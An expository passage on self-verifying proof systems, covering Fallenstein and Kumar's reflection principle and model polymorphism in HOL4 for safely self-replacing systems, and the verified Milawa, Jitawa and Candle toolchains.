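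A strongly inaccessible cardinal is uncountable, larger than the power set of any smaller set, and not a union of fewer than that many smaller sets. Assuming that one exists is more than the argument needs, and much stronger than Harrison's axiom, since ZFC can't prove that such a cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Kumar chose this assumption because set theorists know it well, which makes it easier to believe than a list of conditions written just for this argument. The statement φ can't mention μ, because μ can't contain a copy of itself.

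### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar's example of a self-replacing system is an operating system that can install updates but must never overwrite a certain file. If every update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, including the proof checker, the designers need the reflection principle only once. They need much more if updates may change the mechanism, because they must then trust proofs that later versions will accept.

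The result so far can't be repeated. Inner proofs may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, and if we let them assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer argument needs two. With n inside, it needs n + 1. *Model polymorphism* makes this loss harmless by tying it to the number of updates, much as parametric polymorphism ties it to κ. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each bigger than the one before, with room for the type of individuals at the bottom. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and whatever versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The current system installs v only if it has a proof of this statement:

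for all t: if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)

HOL4 proves that for any v with such a proof, this weaker statement is true:

for all t: if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)

The designers can now verify the first system, v₀. They check directly that it is safe before any update, which is Safe(0, v₀). For t + 1 updates, they assume LCA(t + 1). Any v that v₀ installs has come with a proof, so Safe(t, v) holds. The first update takes the system to v, and v is safe for the other t, so Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds as well. They have therefore shown

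for all t: if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v₀)

which is exactly what v₀ demands of its updates. An update with the same general mechanism can be justified by the same argument, and so can the update after that. For three updates, v₀ needs three cardinals, its successor needs two for the remaining two updates, and so on. To cover every number of updates, the designers have to assume LCA(t) for every t. An even larger cardinal, which set theorists call a Mahlo cardinal, is enough for this.

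Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle but left the self-modifying system for later. MIRI says the next goal is to build toy agents inside HOL that reason in this way. It also reports that the most important practical difficulty, which they hadn't expected from the earlier theory, came from HOL's type variables. The trouble with μ is an example.

### Down to the machine code

A soundness proof for a logic doesn't help much if the program runs on a faulty runtime, as Lean's reference counts showed. The systems that run OCaml or Common Lisp have 15 to 50 MB of source code, while the provers on top may have only a few thousand lines that matter for soundness. Myreen and Davis therefore ran Milawa on their own small Lisp system, Jitawa.

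| Part of Milawa | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers at levels 2 to 11 | Each checker verified the next one |
| Kernel, including the first checker | A HOL4 proof |
| Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code | A HOL4 proof |
| A C program of 200 lines that sets aside memory | No proof |
| The processor | A model of some of its instructions, which the real chip has to match |

Milawa's user interface isn't in the table because it doesn't have to be sound. Users can skip proofs or add any axiom while working. At the end, the interface writes out a complete proof for the verified part to check.

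Candle extends the same kind of guarantee to HOL Light's richer logic. It is written in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in HOL4, so the guarantee also covers Candle's machine code. Both guarantees depend on HOL4, which runs on an ordinary ML system that has not been proved correct.

Of these systems, only Milawa replaces its own checker while running, based on a proof that it has checked. HOL Light, HOL4, Candle and Lean keep the same kernel while they run, and people write and install the next version. The Lean4Lean project is meant to help justify future changes to Lean's kernel, but developers will still make those changes.

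None of these systems searches for improvements to itself and installs them after proving them worthwhile, as a Gödel machine would. Even in Milawa, a person writes each new checker and requests the switch, and the part of the kernel that carries out the switch stays in place. The proof has to show that the new checker accepts no new theorems, but not that it is faster or more useful. As Kookamara explains, the final checker found the soundness proofs for the whole chain, but it wrote them in a form that the first checker could check, so nobody has to trust the final checker in advance.

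Fallenstein and Kumar suggest giving HOL a replaceable checker too. In Milawa, a new checker may accept only formulas that the old one could have proved. In their version, everything the new checker accepts would have to be true in the model. A new checker could then use an axiom that the old one lacked, which Milawa's rule forbids, but each such switch would depend on a large-cardinal assumption. They left open how the two tests would compare in practice.
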